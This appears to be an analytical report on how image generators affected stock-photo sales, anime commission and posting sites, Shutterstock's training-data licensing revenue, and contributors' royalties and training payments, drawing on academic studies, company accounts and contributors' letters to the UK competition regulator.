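In both versions uploads grew faster than sales, which is crowding under the formula. Sales per new image fell by about a third in the 2025 version and about a quarter in the 2026 version, though these figures are rough because they come from dividing one estimate by another. The average artist sells about a fifth less in the 2025 version but about a quarter more in the 2026 version, which estimates more sales and fewer newcomers sharing them. The study therefore supports the claim that the average picture sells less often, but it doesn't settle whether the average seller does worse.

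In the 2026 version, sales by sellers who worked without AI fell by 28% and the number of these sellers fell by 29%. Those who kept uploading sold about as much each as before, so total sales fell because fewer people were uploading. Not all of the others left the business, since the count also excludes artists who switched entirely to generated pictures and photographers who stopped uploading but still sold old files.

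The losses varied by subject. In the 2025 version, the number of new pictures made without AI fell by about 17% for search terms that mostly return people and by 23% for the rest. Goldberg and Lam suggest that signed model releases gave photographers of real people an advantage. Sales of pictures made without AI fell by 38% in the more crowded half of the search terms and by 23% in the less crowded half, so photographers with unusual subjects kept more of their sales.

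Buyers bought more, and the pictures they bought were better by the study's measure. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on earlier sales to predict from an image whether it would sell, and used that prediction as a quality score. The 2026 version reports that the score rose 10% overall and 2% for pictures made without AI, probably because weaker sellers gave up. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam concluded that generated images had made the selection more varied. In 2026 Goldberg reported instead that generated images were heavily concentrated in similar content, which may limit their value to buyers, while people working without AI had moved into niches.

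The sales data are the weakest part of Goldberg and Lam's study. They show whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, so the main estimates assume that any sale came in the month of upload. When Goldberg and Lam instead spread the sales over later months, using a small sample that they had checked twice, the rise in total sales shrank from 48% to about 13%. The fall in sales of images made without AI barely changed, at 34%. The finding that sellers of those images lost sales is therefore much firmer than the finding that the market grew.

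Other events of the same period could have affected the result. The branded terms are mostly editorial, and editorial buyers can't easily use a generator. From late 2022, some buyers who wanted an image of a tennis ball presumably generated their own. That would reduce sales in the open terms but not in the branded ones, and the study's estimate would include the loss in the effect of the generated images on sale. Artists may also have switched from open terms such as tennis balls to branded ones such as Starbucks cups, which would make the gap look bigger. Goldberg and Lam tried other comparison groups to allow for this and got broadly similar results.

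The study also can't show where the extra buyers came from. If the marketplace is Adobe Stock, some of them may have moved from Getty and Shutterstock, which were losing market share to it.

Goldberg and Lam treat the first six months as a period when artists knew about the new rule but it had not yet taken effect, and they found that uploads made without AI were already about 14% lower. But Kneschke counted 8.5 million generated images on Adobe Stock by May 2023. If Goldberg and Lam studied the same marketplace, the early drop could have come from competition as well as discouragement. Their data end in 2024, before the surge of early 2025, so the effects could be larger now.

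### One anime generator, two other markets

The release and theft of an AI image generator in October 2022 affected two other picture markets. On 3 October NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI, released the generator, which was trained on anime-style pictures. Three days later hackers stole the model and put it online, where anyone could download it for free.

In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) studied how a leaked image generator affected Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers post a job and a budget and choose an artist. They argue that Chinese artists and customers had hardly used image generators before the leak. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-body drawings of a standing character, with orders for wallpapers, which the leaked model was unlikely to do well.

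The paper's estimates imply that tachie prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 76%. The paper instead reports a 64% fall in prices, a 121% rise in orders and a 56% rise in revenue, because it treats logarithmic coefficients as percentages. The reported figures are inconsistent, since 121% more orders at 64% lower prices would reduce revenue by about a fifth.

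Most of the growth came from people ordering pictures for their own use, and prices for commercial orders fell by only about 9%. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders. Zhang and colleagues think customers still needed an artist to make changes, which the model couldn't do well.

This evidence is much weaker than the stock study's. It compares only two categories, so anything else that changed demand for character drawings that winter would look like an effect of AI. The paper's very small margins of error don't solve this problem, because two categories are too few to estimate ordinary variation between categories well. The prices are the lowest figure in each customer's stated budget, and the data stop in February 2023.

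*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post anime and manga pictures for anyone to view. Generators were bad at drawing the same character in panel after panel, as comics require, and by November 2022 about 22% of new illustrations were generated but only 4% of new comics. After the generators launched, illustrators who were already on the site posted about 10% less relative to the comic artists. The drop was 14% among those who linked to places where they sold their work.

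Fewer than one in 200 of the existing illustrators switched mainly to AI. Newcomers made most of the AI pictures, and they posted about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Established illustrators posted less than before, and their posts attracted fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures they like. Posting fell more among artists who drew characters from series with more AI pictures, such as Pokémon. The illustrators most exposed to AI also began to avoid tags popular with AI users and to draw characters from more series.

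Kim and colleagues had every post on the site and a comparison group that looks reasonable on the evidence before the launch. They also avoided a technique used in Goldberg and Lam's 2025 paper, which adds one to every count and then takes logarithms. That technique doesn't give true percentages when many counts are zero, which is another reason to trust the signs in the 2025 column above more than the exact sizes. But Pixiv doesn't sell the pictures that Kim and colleagues counted, so their study can't show what happened to the illustrators' income, and its data end in March 2023.

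The same generator brought artists more work on Mihuashi and less attention on Pixiv, probably because the two sites bring pictures and customers together differently. Artists on Mihuashi draw only what customers request, so a faster tool can't fill the site with unsold pictures. Customers set their own budgets, and when the cost of a drawing fell, people who would never have paid the old price placed orders. Artists could use the model too, but they still talked with customers and made the corrections.

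Stock libraries work more like Pixiv than Mihuashi. Contributors make pictures before anyone asks for them, and every upload stays in the library and competes for a place in the search results. The library sets the price, so a photographer can't win back a customer by charging less. Stock buyers need only a finished file, whereas Mihuashi customers were hiring an artist. The growth on Mihuashi also came mostly from private customers, while nearly all stock buyers are businesses. The Mihuashi results are therefore a poor guide for stock contributors, though they may apply to illustrators who take commissions.

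### Generated pictures that buyers didn't want

Generated images have made it harder for some buyers to find what they want. In October 2025 one customer cancelled a free trial of Adobe Stock after finding that most of the results were generated. He wrote on the forum that he could make such pictures himself without paying Adobe $30 a month. A forum volunteer recommended the filter that excludes generated files, but others replied in 2026 that unlabelled ones got through it. One designer still saw mostly AI illustrations with the filter on, and found them nearly impossible to edit.

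The consequences can be worse for people who work with facts. In a forum thread titled *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use*, a film-maker said he had put ten downloaded clips into an edit before noticing that at least three were AI-generated. They had nearly gone into the finished film. Another customer wrote in February 2026 that his organisation has to tell the public when a picture is AI-generated, and that wrong labels left him guessing. Complaints from annoyed customers don't show how often this happens, but both of these buyers had tried to get real material and failed.

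Pictures of war and disaster carry the greatest risk. Adobe's guidelines forbid titles, keywords and prompts that suggest a generated image shows a real news event, so a contributor can't sell an invented ruined street under the name of a city that is being bombed. But the contributor can still sell the picture as a ruined street, and a website that licenses it can add the city's name in a caption. A correct label protects only the buyer, because the website's readers see whatever the publisher prints beside the picture.

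## Selling the libraries as training data

Stock libraries held hundreds of millions of pictures, each with a written description, which developers of image generators needed. The developers paid the libraries for files to train on while their generators were starting to draw buyers away. Shutterstock's training-data business grew for about three years and helped produce record revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the part of the company's accounts that includes this business shrank by 46%.

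### What a training licence covers

A training licence lets an AI developer copy a library's files and train models on them. The contracts are confidential, so most of what outsiders know comes from press interviews and Shutterstock's accounts.

Developers usually buy in bulk, and may take most of a library or only part, such as the video. Each file comes with metadata, including a description. A model can learn what nurses look like from photos alone, but it needs the words to connect those photos with a prompt that mentions a nurse. Shutterstock considers the descriptions so central that it defines the product in its 2025 accounts as access to its metadata for training AI models, even though developers use the pictures and clips too.

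A training licence permits almost the reverse of what a royalty-free licence does. A developer can train a model on a photo of a nurse but normally can't publish the photo or pass it on, while a designer with a royalty-free licence can print it in a brochure.

At the end of 2025, Shutterstock had about $35.3 million of signed work still to deliver, mostly data, and expected to deliver it over five years. Some of its data customers had the right to cancel, and at the end of 2024 it was holding back $13.0 million in case they did. The end date of a training licence has less effect than that of an ordinary licence, because a developer that deletes the files still has a model trained on them.

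Libraries sell these licences to several developers at once, and exclusivity would make little sense for either side. If five developers would each pay $30 million for the same files, a library would need more than $150 million from one of them to turn the others away. That buyer would get little for the extra money, because its rivals could still scrape the web or license files from another library. The other library might have many of the same pictures, since contributors often upload their work to several libraries.

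The timing of delivery mainly affects the accounts, since Shutterstock books revenue from a data deal when it delivers the metadata. If it delivers a $30 million order in two equal batches, in March and September, it reports $15 million from the order in both the first and third quarters and nothing in the other two.

### Why developers paid when they could scrape

Developers had already trained generators on pictures they scraped from the web for free. Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 30 people, reported that tech companies considered the technology too expensive to build without free web data. Five billion pictures would cost $100 million to $200 million at the 2 to 4 cents per image that the stock library Freepik charged, and $5 billion to $10 billion at the $1 to $2 that the data broker Defined.ai quoted.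 Paid collections could therefore supplement scraped ones but not replace them.

Legal risk was one reason to license the libraries. Copyright holders were suing AI companies, and no court had settled whether training without permission was lawful. For a company of Google's size, $25 million was a small price for reducing that risk. But a developer that licensed one library and scraped everything else could still be sued over the rest, so the legal motive was strongest for developers that wanted to train only on licensed pictures.

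Developers also wanted material they couldn't get by scraping. Edward Klaris, a lawyer who advised owners of archives, described a rush for "private collections of stuff that is not available to be scraped." A scraper can copy the previews on a stock site, but these are small and usually watermarked, and AI systems have reproduced the Getty Images watermark in their output. A training licence gives the developer full-size files without watermarks.

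Stock pictures also have better descriptions than most pictures on the web. The text beside a scraped photo may be a slogan or a file name, while a stock contributor picks keywords to help buyers find the picture. This advantage has shrunk because developers can now have a model write a new caption for every image, as OpenAI did when it trained DALL-E 3 in 2023.

Signed releases offered some protection too. Daniela Braga, chief executive of Defined.ai, told Reuters that she avoided buying photos from "platform" companies such as Photobucket, an image-hosting site popular in the early 2000s, because an AI model might generate a likeness of someone who never approved it. Photobucket had changed its terms of service in October 2023 to claim the right to sell users' uploads for AI training. People who modeled for stock photos had at least signed releases, though probably few of them had AI training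 in mind.

### Known deals and prices

Most of the public prices date from 2023 and 2024.

| When | Seller | Buyer | Material | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early customer, by April 2024 | Shutterstock | OpenAI | Not public | Not public |
| Months after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 | Shutterstock | Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple | Hundreds of millions of images, videos and music files | $25–50 million each at first |
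| 2023 | Getty Images | Nvidia | Creative pictures | Not public |
| By April 2024 | Freepik | Two large tech companies | Most of its 200 million images | 2–4 cents per image |
| April 2024, still in talks | Photobucket | Several tech companies | Up to 13 billion photos and videos | 5 cents–$1 per photo, over $1 per video |
| By March 2026 | Shutterstock | Black Forest Labs, Runway and ElevenLabs | Not public | Not public |

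One person familiar with the arrangements named Shutterstock's four big customers. Jarrod Yahes, then the company's chief financial officer, gave the price range. He wouldn't discuss individual contracts but said most of the deals had since grown. These were huge orders for a stock library. In 2021 Shutterstock's 25 largest customers together brought in less than $54 million.

In Getty's best-known arrangement, the chip company Nvidia trained an image generator on Getty's creative pictures in 2023, and Getty sold access to it under its own name. Getty has linked AI to the strength of its licensing business but has not published a figure for training revenue, according to Kaptur's *The Hidden Economy Behind AI Data Licensing Takes Center Stage*, a roughly mid-2025 essay by image-industry consultant Paul Melcher.

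Shutterstock (2026) announced in March that it was adding long-form video, templates, fonts and podcasts to its training catalogue. It named OpenAI, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, Runway and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs among the companies it worked with, but gave no prices.

The price per image in one of Shutterstock's big deals depends on how many images the deal covered. Shutterstock had just over 400 million images in early 2022. A developer that licensed all of them would have paid about 6 cents each in a $25 million deal and about 12.5 cents each in a $50 million deal. For 200 million images, the price would have been between 12.5 and 25 cents each. If the money also paid for video and music, the price per image was lower.

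A developer that took the whole collection at 6 cents an image paid less for each picture than the 20 to 30 cents a customer on a large subscription pays for one download. But the library sold every picture in the deal, including the millions that no ordinary customer had ever downloaded. A $25 million sale equals the revenue from about 5.9 million ordinary downloads at Shutterstock's 2022 average of $4.22, or roughly 12 days of business at that year's pace.

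Melcher estimated 13.5 cents per image by dividing Shutterstock's 2023 income from AI developers, about $104 million, by the 771 million images in its archive. He thought this matched the prices of data vendors such as DatasetShop, which charged 1 to 25 cents a photo for bulk collections. But the $104 million came from all the buyers combined. If five developers had paid equal shares, each would have paid 2.7 cents per image, close to Freepik's price.

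The two sets of Shutterstock figures are also only roughly consistent. Four deals at $25 million to $50 million each total $100 million to $200 million, before counting OpenAI or any smaller customer. Either most of the deals were worth close to $25 million, or Shutterstock booked part of the money in other years.

Video costs more than pictures. Kaptur, citing Bloomberg, reported prices of $1 to $2 a minute for creators' unused footage, and up to $4 for premium material such as 4K drone shots. At those rates, a 20-second clip would bring in 33 cents to $1.33, at least eight times Freepik's price for a picture. Defined.ai's price for longer films is $100 to $300 an hour, or about $1.70 to $5 a minute.

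Defined.ai charged far more for photos than Freepik did, partly because it obtained consent from the people whose data it used and removed personal information. The most expensive material was also the hardest to find. One Brazilian supplier's highest-priced images showed crime scenes, surgery and war injuries, which developers needed to train systems that block such pictures. Generic photos, such as a picture of a nurse, have many substitutes, so a library that sells millions of them has little power to raise the price.

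### The economics of selling the same files twice

Training deals look like very good business for a library because it has already collected the files, delivering them costs little, and it can sell the same files to other developers. Most of what remains of the fee after contributors are paid is profit.

The weakness is repeat business. A designer needs new pictures every month, but a developer that has copied an archive already has it. The developer might pay again for files that the library has added since, for a longer term or for new uses. If the contracts require none of that, a library's income from training depends heavily on finding new buyers:

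revenue in a year = price per file × (new buyers × files in the archive + returning buyers × files added that year)

Suppose a library has 400 million files, adds 50 million a year and charges 8 cents per file. A new buyer pays $32 million for the archive, and a returning buyer pays $4 million for the year's additions. For simplicity, suppose the price for new buyers stays at $32 million as the archive grows.

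| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buyers | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Returning buyers | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Revenue | $160 million | $84 million | $28 million |

Revenue falls by more than four-fifths, even though the price hasn't changed, the library has grown and every customer has come back. Few companies can afford to train a large image model, so a library may sell to most of the biggest ones early. Annual fees for continued use would prevent the fall, but a developer with other sources of pictures has little reason to accept the fees.

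A library also has to weigh the fee against the harm that the finished model may do. In the third quarter of 2026 Shutterstock's Content revenue was $36 million lower than a year earlier, so one deal at the 2023 prices would have roughly covered that quarter's shortfall. Generators probably caused only part of the shortfall. If Shutterstock had refused to sell, Google and Meta could have scraped more pictures or bought them from Freepik, and Shutterstock would have faced the same competition without the fee. Libraries might have done better by refusing together, but only if scraping had also stopped.

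### Shutterstock's training revenue

Shutterstock's figures are the best public record of this market, but they combine training licences with other revenue in a line called Data, Distribution, and Services. According to edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings, the other parts are the distribution of GIFs through GIPHY, which earns money from advertising and partnerships, and custom production by Shutterstock Studios.

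The line's revenue was $137.3 million in 2023, $175.3 million in 2024 and $203.3 million in 2025. If the 2023 figure includes all of the $104 million that AI developers paid that year, training data accounted for about three-quarters of it and everything else for about $33 million.

The last column of the table is the total for the latest four quarters, which smooths out the effect of delivery dates. Some of the 2024 quarterly figures in these totals are calculated from Shutterstock's reported growth rates.

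| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Latest four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $39.7 million | about −2% | $175 million |
| April–June 2025 | $67.2 million | +34% | $192 million |
| July–September 2025 | $65.7 million | +40% | $210 million |
| October–December 2025 | $30.7 million | −19% | $203 million |
| January–March 2026 | $21.0 million | −47% | $185 million |
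| April–June 2026 | $56.1 million | −16% | $174 million |
| July–September 2026 | $15.8 million | −76% | $124 million |

Shutterstock's revenue from this line of business fell from $172.6 million in the first nine months of 2025 to $93.0 million in the same period of 2026. The line supplied less than a quarter of the company's revenue in the 2025 period, but it accounted for almost half of the fall in total revenue a year later. The figure for the latest quarter comes from secwatch.observer, and the rest from Shutterstock's own results.

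Training sales probably fell faster than the whole line. If GIPHY and the studios still brought in about $33 million a year, or $8 million a quarter, then training licences earned about $57 million in the third quarter of 2025 and less than $8 million a year later. The other parts may have changed since 2023, but there is no sign that they caused the drop. Shutterstock (2025) reported that every part of the line grew by at least 10% in 2024, and its distribution and services work grew again in 2025. GIPHY extended its partnership with Meta in May 2026, according to Shutterstock's list of announcements.

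### Why the revenue fell

In its results for the first half of 2026, Shutterstock offered one explanation for the fall, that revenue varies with the timing of deliveries. In April its chief executive at the time, Paul Hennessy, also pointed to a "robust pipeline of major opportunities." Timing clearly matters, as the line's revenue went from $21.0 million in one quarter to $56.1 million in the next. Shutterstock had also acknowledged that delivery dates raised revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which made the following year's figure look worse by comparison.

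But late deliveries can't easily explain a whole year of decline. The four-quarter total has fallen four times in a row and is now below the total for 2023. To match its 2025 total, the line would have to bring in about $110 million in the last quarter of 2026, but its best quarter since the start of 2025 brought in $67.2 million. Quartr's *Shutterstock (SSTK) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), compiled from company documents, attributes part of the second-quarter decline to "lower data deal activity", which suggests fewer or smaller deals.

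The signed work awaiting delivery at the end of 2025 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It was worth $35.3 million, only about a sixth of what the line had earned that year, and Shutterstock expected to earn it over five years. But the line then earned $93.0 million in nine months, so most of that revenue came from contracts not counted in the $35.3 million. Some were presumably new, and others may have been left out because US accounting rules let companies exclude contracts that last a year or less.

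One-off purchases fit the figures best. The line grew by 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, then shrank, as expected from the example above once the biggest buyers had their archives. About $5.0 million of the $28.0 million increase in 2025 was money that Shutterstock had held back for possible refunds and then released into revenue. Without it, the line would have grown by about 13% that year.

It's less clear that developers have enough images. Most of the early customers had enlarged their deals by April 2024, and Shutterstock credited its growth in 2025 partly to deliveries to existing customers. Developers therefore kept buying for at least two years, and if they did run out of reasons to buy more, it was around the end of 2025. Shutterstock doesn't publish how many data customers it has or how many renew, so its accounts don't show how many developers had enough images and how many found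 a cheaper source.

Synthetic data could be such a source, since a developer can generate pictures and train the next model on them without paying a library. Kaptur argues that models trained on their own output get worse with each generation, an effect called model collapse. The effect is real, but it is strongest when generated pictures replace real ones. A developer that already has an archive can mix the two and avoid much of the damage. Melcher also advises the image industry, which benefits if developers believe they need real photographs. Developers may well be buying fewer pictures because of synthetic data, but nothing in Shutterstock's figures shows this.

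The evidence on whether legal pressure increases data licensing is mixed. In mid-2025 Melcher expected developers to face growing pressure to pay for data. A US court had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' material, and EU rules requiring developers to disclose information about their training data were about to take effect. Shutterstock's four-quarter total peaked that September, then fell while those rules were in force. In November 2025 Getty lost most of its UK case against Stability AI, which may have made developers less worried about scraping. Revenue began to fall in the same quarter, but big licences take months to negotiate, so the judgment can hardly explain the fall.

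There is better evidence of **demand for other kinds of data**, although most of it is what Shutterstock is trying to sell. In February 2026 the company planned to offer "data creation and enrichment" alongside its existing files. In March it added long-form video and podcasts to the catalogue, and by August it was also advertising tools for evaluating models. A company usually makes such changes because customers ask for them or because the old product is selling badly. Buyers already wanted more video in 2024, when Photobucket's chief executive said one had asked for more than a billion videos, more than the site had.

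Shutterstock owns a large footage collection, including Pond5's, so it should have held up better if video were the whole explanation. Developers may have bought footage elsewhere, for instance from creators selling unused clips by the minute. They may also want recordings that no archive contains, such as a person performing the same kitchen task filmed from several angles. Shutterstock can produce those through its studios, but it has to pay for each new shoot, whereas it could resell its old photos repeatedly at almost no cost.

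## What contributors earned

A photographer with a picture of a nurse in Shutterstock's library can earn money from it in two ways. When a hospital licenses the picture for a brochure, the photographer gets a royalty. When an AI developer buys a collection that includes the picture, the photographer gets a training payment, usually months later and combined with payments for other files. Almost everyone who sells regularly earns much more from royalties than from training payments. Some long-standing contributors' royalties fell by half or more in 2025 and 2026, and training payments replaced little of the loss.

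### Royalty rates since 2022

Shutterstock still pays for pictures using the royalty levels it introduced in June 2020, which range from 15% to 40% and reset each January. In the Competition and Markets Authority's *Response to Invitation to Comment on Remedies (Rule 12)* (2026), a contributor with more than 16 years on both Shutterstock and Getty pointed out that a picture may earn 15% in January and 35% or 40% in November, though the subscriber pays the same fee in both months. The reset matters most to heavy sellers, since someone who licenses fewer than 100 files a year stays at 15% throughout.

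When Shutterstock bought the footage library Pond5 in May 2022, it told contributors that their rates would not change. Pond5 then paid 40% of each sale, or 60% for exclusive video. On 15 January 2025 it cut these to 30% and 40%, so an exclusive clip that sells for $50 now earns $20 instead of $30. These figures come from one of 15 contributors' letters about the Getty merger in the Competition and Markets Authority's *Contributor responses to the Interim Report* (2026). The writer, identified as Contributor I, linked to Pond5's own announcements.

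iStock's contributors also start again each January, and those without an exclusive contract begin at 15%. Liz Leyden, a British contributor, wrote that her contract promised 30% of sales but that iStock pays her 20% on some kinds of sale, and that more and more customers seem to be buying that way. Getty Images offers new contributors a non-exclusive agreement first, and they can apply later for an exclusive one with higher rates.

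Contributor I, who also wrote the letter about the January reset, said that income had fallen since 2020 mainly because of fewer downloads, not lower pay for each one. Shutterstock's accounts support this for the past year, when the number of downloads fell and revenue per download held steady.

### What an average download pays

The second-quarter results that Shutterstock published in August 2026 allow a rough estimate of the royalty on one download. Customers paid $165.7 million for Content and made 98.7 million paid downloads, or about $1.68 per download. A contributor with a 15% royalty rate would earn 25 cents per download, and one with a 40% rate would earn 67 cents.

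The true figures are probably lower, because unused subscription downloads raise this average but not the royalties Shutterstock pays. The revenue also includes music, video clips and Envato's templates, and Envato's authors work under separate terms.

Prices also vary widely around the average. If 90 of every 100 downloads came from large subscriptions at 30 cents each and the other ten were single purchases at $14.10, the average price would be $1.68, as in the accounts. A contributor at 15% would earn the ten-cent minimum on each subscription download and $2.12 on each single purchase. The contributor's average would be 30 cents per download, but nine in ten downloads would earn only ten cents.

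Contributors' own figures vary widely. D.R., who lives in Portugal and has about 30,000 files, told the Competition and Markets Authority that royalties that had never been below 38 cents a download fell to as little as 10 cents after 2020. Contributor I has earned more than $700,000 from Shutterstock on over 1.2 million downloads, an average of about 58 cents each, but some of that money was earned before the pay cut. Contributor I also reported Getty payments of 1.2 to 2 cents for some downloads.

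Contributors' earnings depend more on the number of sales than on the rate. If Shutterstock's roughly two million contributors had shared the quarter's downloads equally, each would have had about 49 and earned about $12 at 25 cents per download.

### How libraries share training money

Shutterstock pays contributors for AI training through its Contributor Fund. According to Shutterstock, contributors get an average of 20% of the revenue from data licences. The company divides the money according to how many of each person's files, with their descriptions, were in the collections it sold. If a developer paid $30 million for 200 million files, contributors would share $6 million at that average rate, or 3 cents a file. A photographer with 2,000 files in the collection would get $60. The fund also takes in money from generated images that customers download on Shutterstock's site.

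When Shutterstock licenses photos as data, one that has never sold earns its contributor as much as a bestseller. Since June 2023 Shutterstock has also accepted some files only for data licensing, so contributors can be paid for pictures it rejected for its main library.

Shutterstock launched its training datasets in July 2021 but gave contributors no way to opt out until January 2023. Before then it relied on a clause in its contributor terms that let it develop new products. Contributors have had separate opt-out settings for images and video since August 2024. Opting out keeps files out of future datasets but doesn't remove them from models already trained.

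Contributors also can't check their payments. Shutterstock keeps a database of every file in every dataset, but contributors see only a single sum in a column of their earnings summary. Contributor I noticed a long decline in downloads after opting out of a licence type in 2020 and wondered whether the two were connected. The pandemic and the new royalty system began in the same months, and Shutterstock doesn't give contributors the search data they would need to find out.

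Adobe trains Firefly on its own library, Adobe Stock, so the training brings in no fee from an outside developer to share with contributors. Adobe instead pays them a bonus each September, at its own discretion. Adobe (2023) based the first bonus on all of a contributor's approved images and the licences those images sold in a year, with more weight on licences. A year later, Adobe (2024) counted every video ever approved, but only those photos and illustrations approved in the previous 12 months. It planned to base any later bonuses on new files. A photographer who stopped uploading in 2023 would drop out of that calculation, though Adobe could go on selling a generator trained on the old pictures.

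Adobe's *Announcing the 2025 Firefly bonus for Contributors* (2025) added generated images to the count used for the bonus, so people who upload them in bulk now share it with photographers. According to Adobe, the fourth bonus, on 17 September 2026, followed the same rule. Adobe usually pays out only balances of $25 or more, but it lowers the minimum to $1 for bonus recipients for three months, which suggests that many bonuses are small. A volunteer in the forum thread *Adobe Firefly bonus programme in 2025* (2025) noted that Adobe had never revealed a precise formula for the bonus.

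Shutterstock lets contributors opt out of training and Adobe doesn't, yet several letters to the CMA described Adobe as the fair alternative, and one praised Adobe's "opt-in mechanisms". Shutterstock also pays for training, contrary to some of the letters, though their writers may have received very little.

Getty Images paid contributors later than Shutterstock and Adobe did. When it launched its generator with Nvidia in September 2023, Getty promised to pay contributors for any of their content in the training set. In November 2024, contributors still didn't know when Getty would pay or how much, according to *Where's the Pay?* (Alex, 2024). Alex, a stock photographer in Lisbon, had by then received training payments from Shutterstock, Adobe and Pond5. A reader later commented that Getty had paid "just pennies" and that contributors had to download a report file to find the amount.

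### Reported training payments

| Payment | Recipient | Amount | Per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock, May 2023 | Photographer with 2,112 images, at the survey's median rate | about $15 | 0.69 cents |
| Shutterstock, May 2023 | Highest rate in the same survey (1,480 images) | about $56 | 3.78 cents |
| Shutterstock, October 2025 | Victoria Sergeeva, Turkey (16,960 files) | $5.35 | 0.03 cents |
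| Adobe, September 2025 | Victoria Sergeeva | $286.70 | Not known |
| Adobe, September 2025 | Forum reports (10,000 photos) | about $400 | 4 cents |
| Adobe, year not given | Contributor I | $225.47 | Not known |

The first two rows come from Robert Kneschke, the photo producer who also counted Adobe Stock's generated images. According to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023), he asked 58 other photographers what the fund had paid them and how many images they had. He multiplied the median payment per image by Shutterstock's 615 million images to estimate a total payout of $4.24 million.

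That estimate is rough. A total depends on the mean rate, which was 0.78 cents and would give $4.8 million. Both totals assume that the survey represents all contributors, but its median portfolio was about seven times as large as the Shutterstock average, so the survey missed most small contributors. The rate per image is more useful because it depends less on portfolio size.

Kneschke thought the payment was too small and compared it with Shutterstock's sales of over $215 million. Data revenue is a fairer comparison. If AI developers paid Shutterstock about $104 million in 2023, a 20% share for contributors would have been about $21 million. The fund paid twice a year at the time, so each payout would have averaged more than $10 million. The May payout was probably smaller because it covered earlier and smaller deals.

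Sergeeva's $5.35 is harder to explain. At Kneschke's median rate, her 16,960 files would have earned about $117, and she wrote that it was her only payment from the fund. Developers may have bought collections that included few of her files, but no one outside Shutterstock can check without a list of the files sold.

The Adobe forum figure comes from RedShark News, a video-industry site, which described the amounts users reported as generally modest. Adobe counts licences as well as files, so two people with 10,000 photos each can get very different bonuses.

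Shutterstock's accounts give an upper limit for the fund. If GIPHY and the studios earned about as much in 2025 as they seem to have earned in 2023, training licences brought in about $170 million in 2025 and the contributors' share was about $34 million. That is an average of at most $17 for each of Shutterstock's two million contributors.

### The evidence on royalties

Royalty data are scarcer than data on training payments, and every source has a bias.

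| Source | Sample and period | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty's annual reports | All contributors and partners, 2022 and 2024 | About $224 million, then nearly $220 million | Combines individuals with companies such as AFP |
| Letters to the CMA | 15 contributors, written in early 2026 | Steep falls, up to 85% | People with grievances were likelier to write |
| Alex's blog | One photographer, 2022–2024 | Regular training payments from three libraries | An active seller who has stayed in the business |

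Getty's totals are the most reliable figures. Royalties fell by about 2% in two years, while the library grew from 520 million to 635 million files. Contributor I argued that this showed falling pay per file, and the average did drop from about 43 cents to 35 cents a year. But that average falls whenever new people add files, even if nobody's income changes. The latest total is for 2024, so it predates the long decline in Shutterstock's Content revenue and the worst personal accounts of earnings.

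Shutterstock publishes no comparable figure. Its accounts include contributor royalties in the cost of revenue, along with hosting and payment processing. *Turn your creativity into income*, its contributor recruitment page, advertises "over $1 billion" paid since 2003. The company passed $1 billion when it had about half as many contributors as in 2021, so the total doesn't show what contributors have earned recently.

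The letters to the CMA are more detailed but less representative, because nearly all the writers wanted the regulator to block the merger or attach conditions. Seven of the 15 cited the same 74% cut at Shutterstock in 2020. That figure is the worst case, a drop from 38 cents to ten.

Sergeeva's letter is the most useful because it gives dates. She has sold through Shutterstock and iStock since 2010, and stock is her main professional income. Her earnings fell sharply in July 2025 and again in December and January, although her portfolio had stayed the same size or grown. In several months she made half or even a third of what she had made in the same period of 2023 and 2024. She blamed contributors' weak bargaining power, but Shutterstock didn't change its royalty percentages that July. The fall in downloads fits the timing better, since Shutterstock's Content revenue started shrinking in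 the same quarter.

Her loss was still much bigger than the company's. Shutterstock's Content revenue fell by between 5% and 12% a quarter over those months, so some of her sales must have gone to other contributors or to buyers on cheaper plans. Competition from newer files, including generated ones at libraries that accept them, could explain the gap, and so could a change in search ranking.

Contributor G, who began supplying footage to Shutterstock in 2005 and has nearly 40,000 clips there and on Pond5, reported an 85% fall in annual royalties from Shutterstock. G blamed lower prices and retroactive contract changes, and said royalties per sale had dropped from more than $50 to 30 cents. According to My Stock Photo, Shutterstock paid a flat 30% on footage before June 2020, which would be just under $30 on a clip priced at nearly $100, so some of the $50 sales may have been at higher prices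 or on other sites. Even if G's amounts are right, much of the fall probably happened before usable video generators existed.

Mr Wainwright, a news photographer with 26 years in the trade, made a similar complaint. He wrote that a non-exclusive picture for a news website was worth £50 to an agency around 2010 and is worth £1.50 now. He blamed agencies for undercutting each other with bulk deals for newspapers. Publishers can't replace his pictures with generated ones, so pay can collapse for reasons other than AI.

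None of these sources includes contributors who have quit. If the people who lost the most income were the most likely to leave, surveys of the remaining contributors understate the losses. The letters to regulators overstate them, because photographers whose income had held steady had less reason to write.

### Lost royalties against training payments

Emmanuel Lavigne, a Canadian contributor, told the Competition and Markets Authority that he had earned about 83,000 Canadian dollars since 2018 from some 16,800 files on ten platforms. That is roughly 45 US cents per file per year, or somewhat more if his portfolio was smaller at the start.

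The photographer would earn $138 a year from two Shutterstock payouts at Kneschke's median rate and $400 from an Adobe bonus at the forum rate, for a total of $538.

| Fall in royalties | Royalties lost in a year | Training payments | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $538 | +$38 |
| 19% | $950 | $538 | −$412 |
| 50% | $2,500 | $538 | −$1,962 |

Training payments cover a fall in royalties of up to about 11%. Shutterstock's paid downloads fell 19% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a photographer whose sales matched the company's would be worse off. A second fall of 19% would leave royalties 34% below where they started, a loss of $1,720 a year. Training payments wouldn't grow to match, because contributors get 20% of Shutterstock's data revenue, which has been shrinking.

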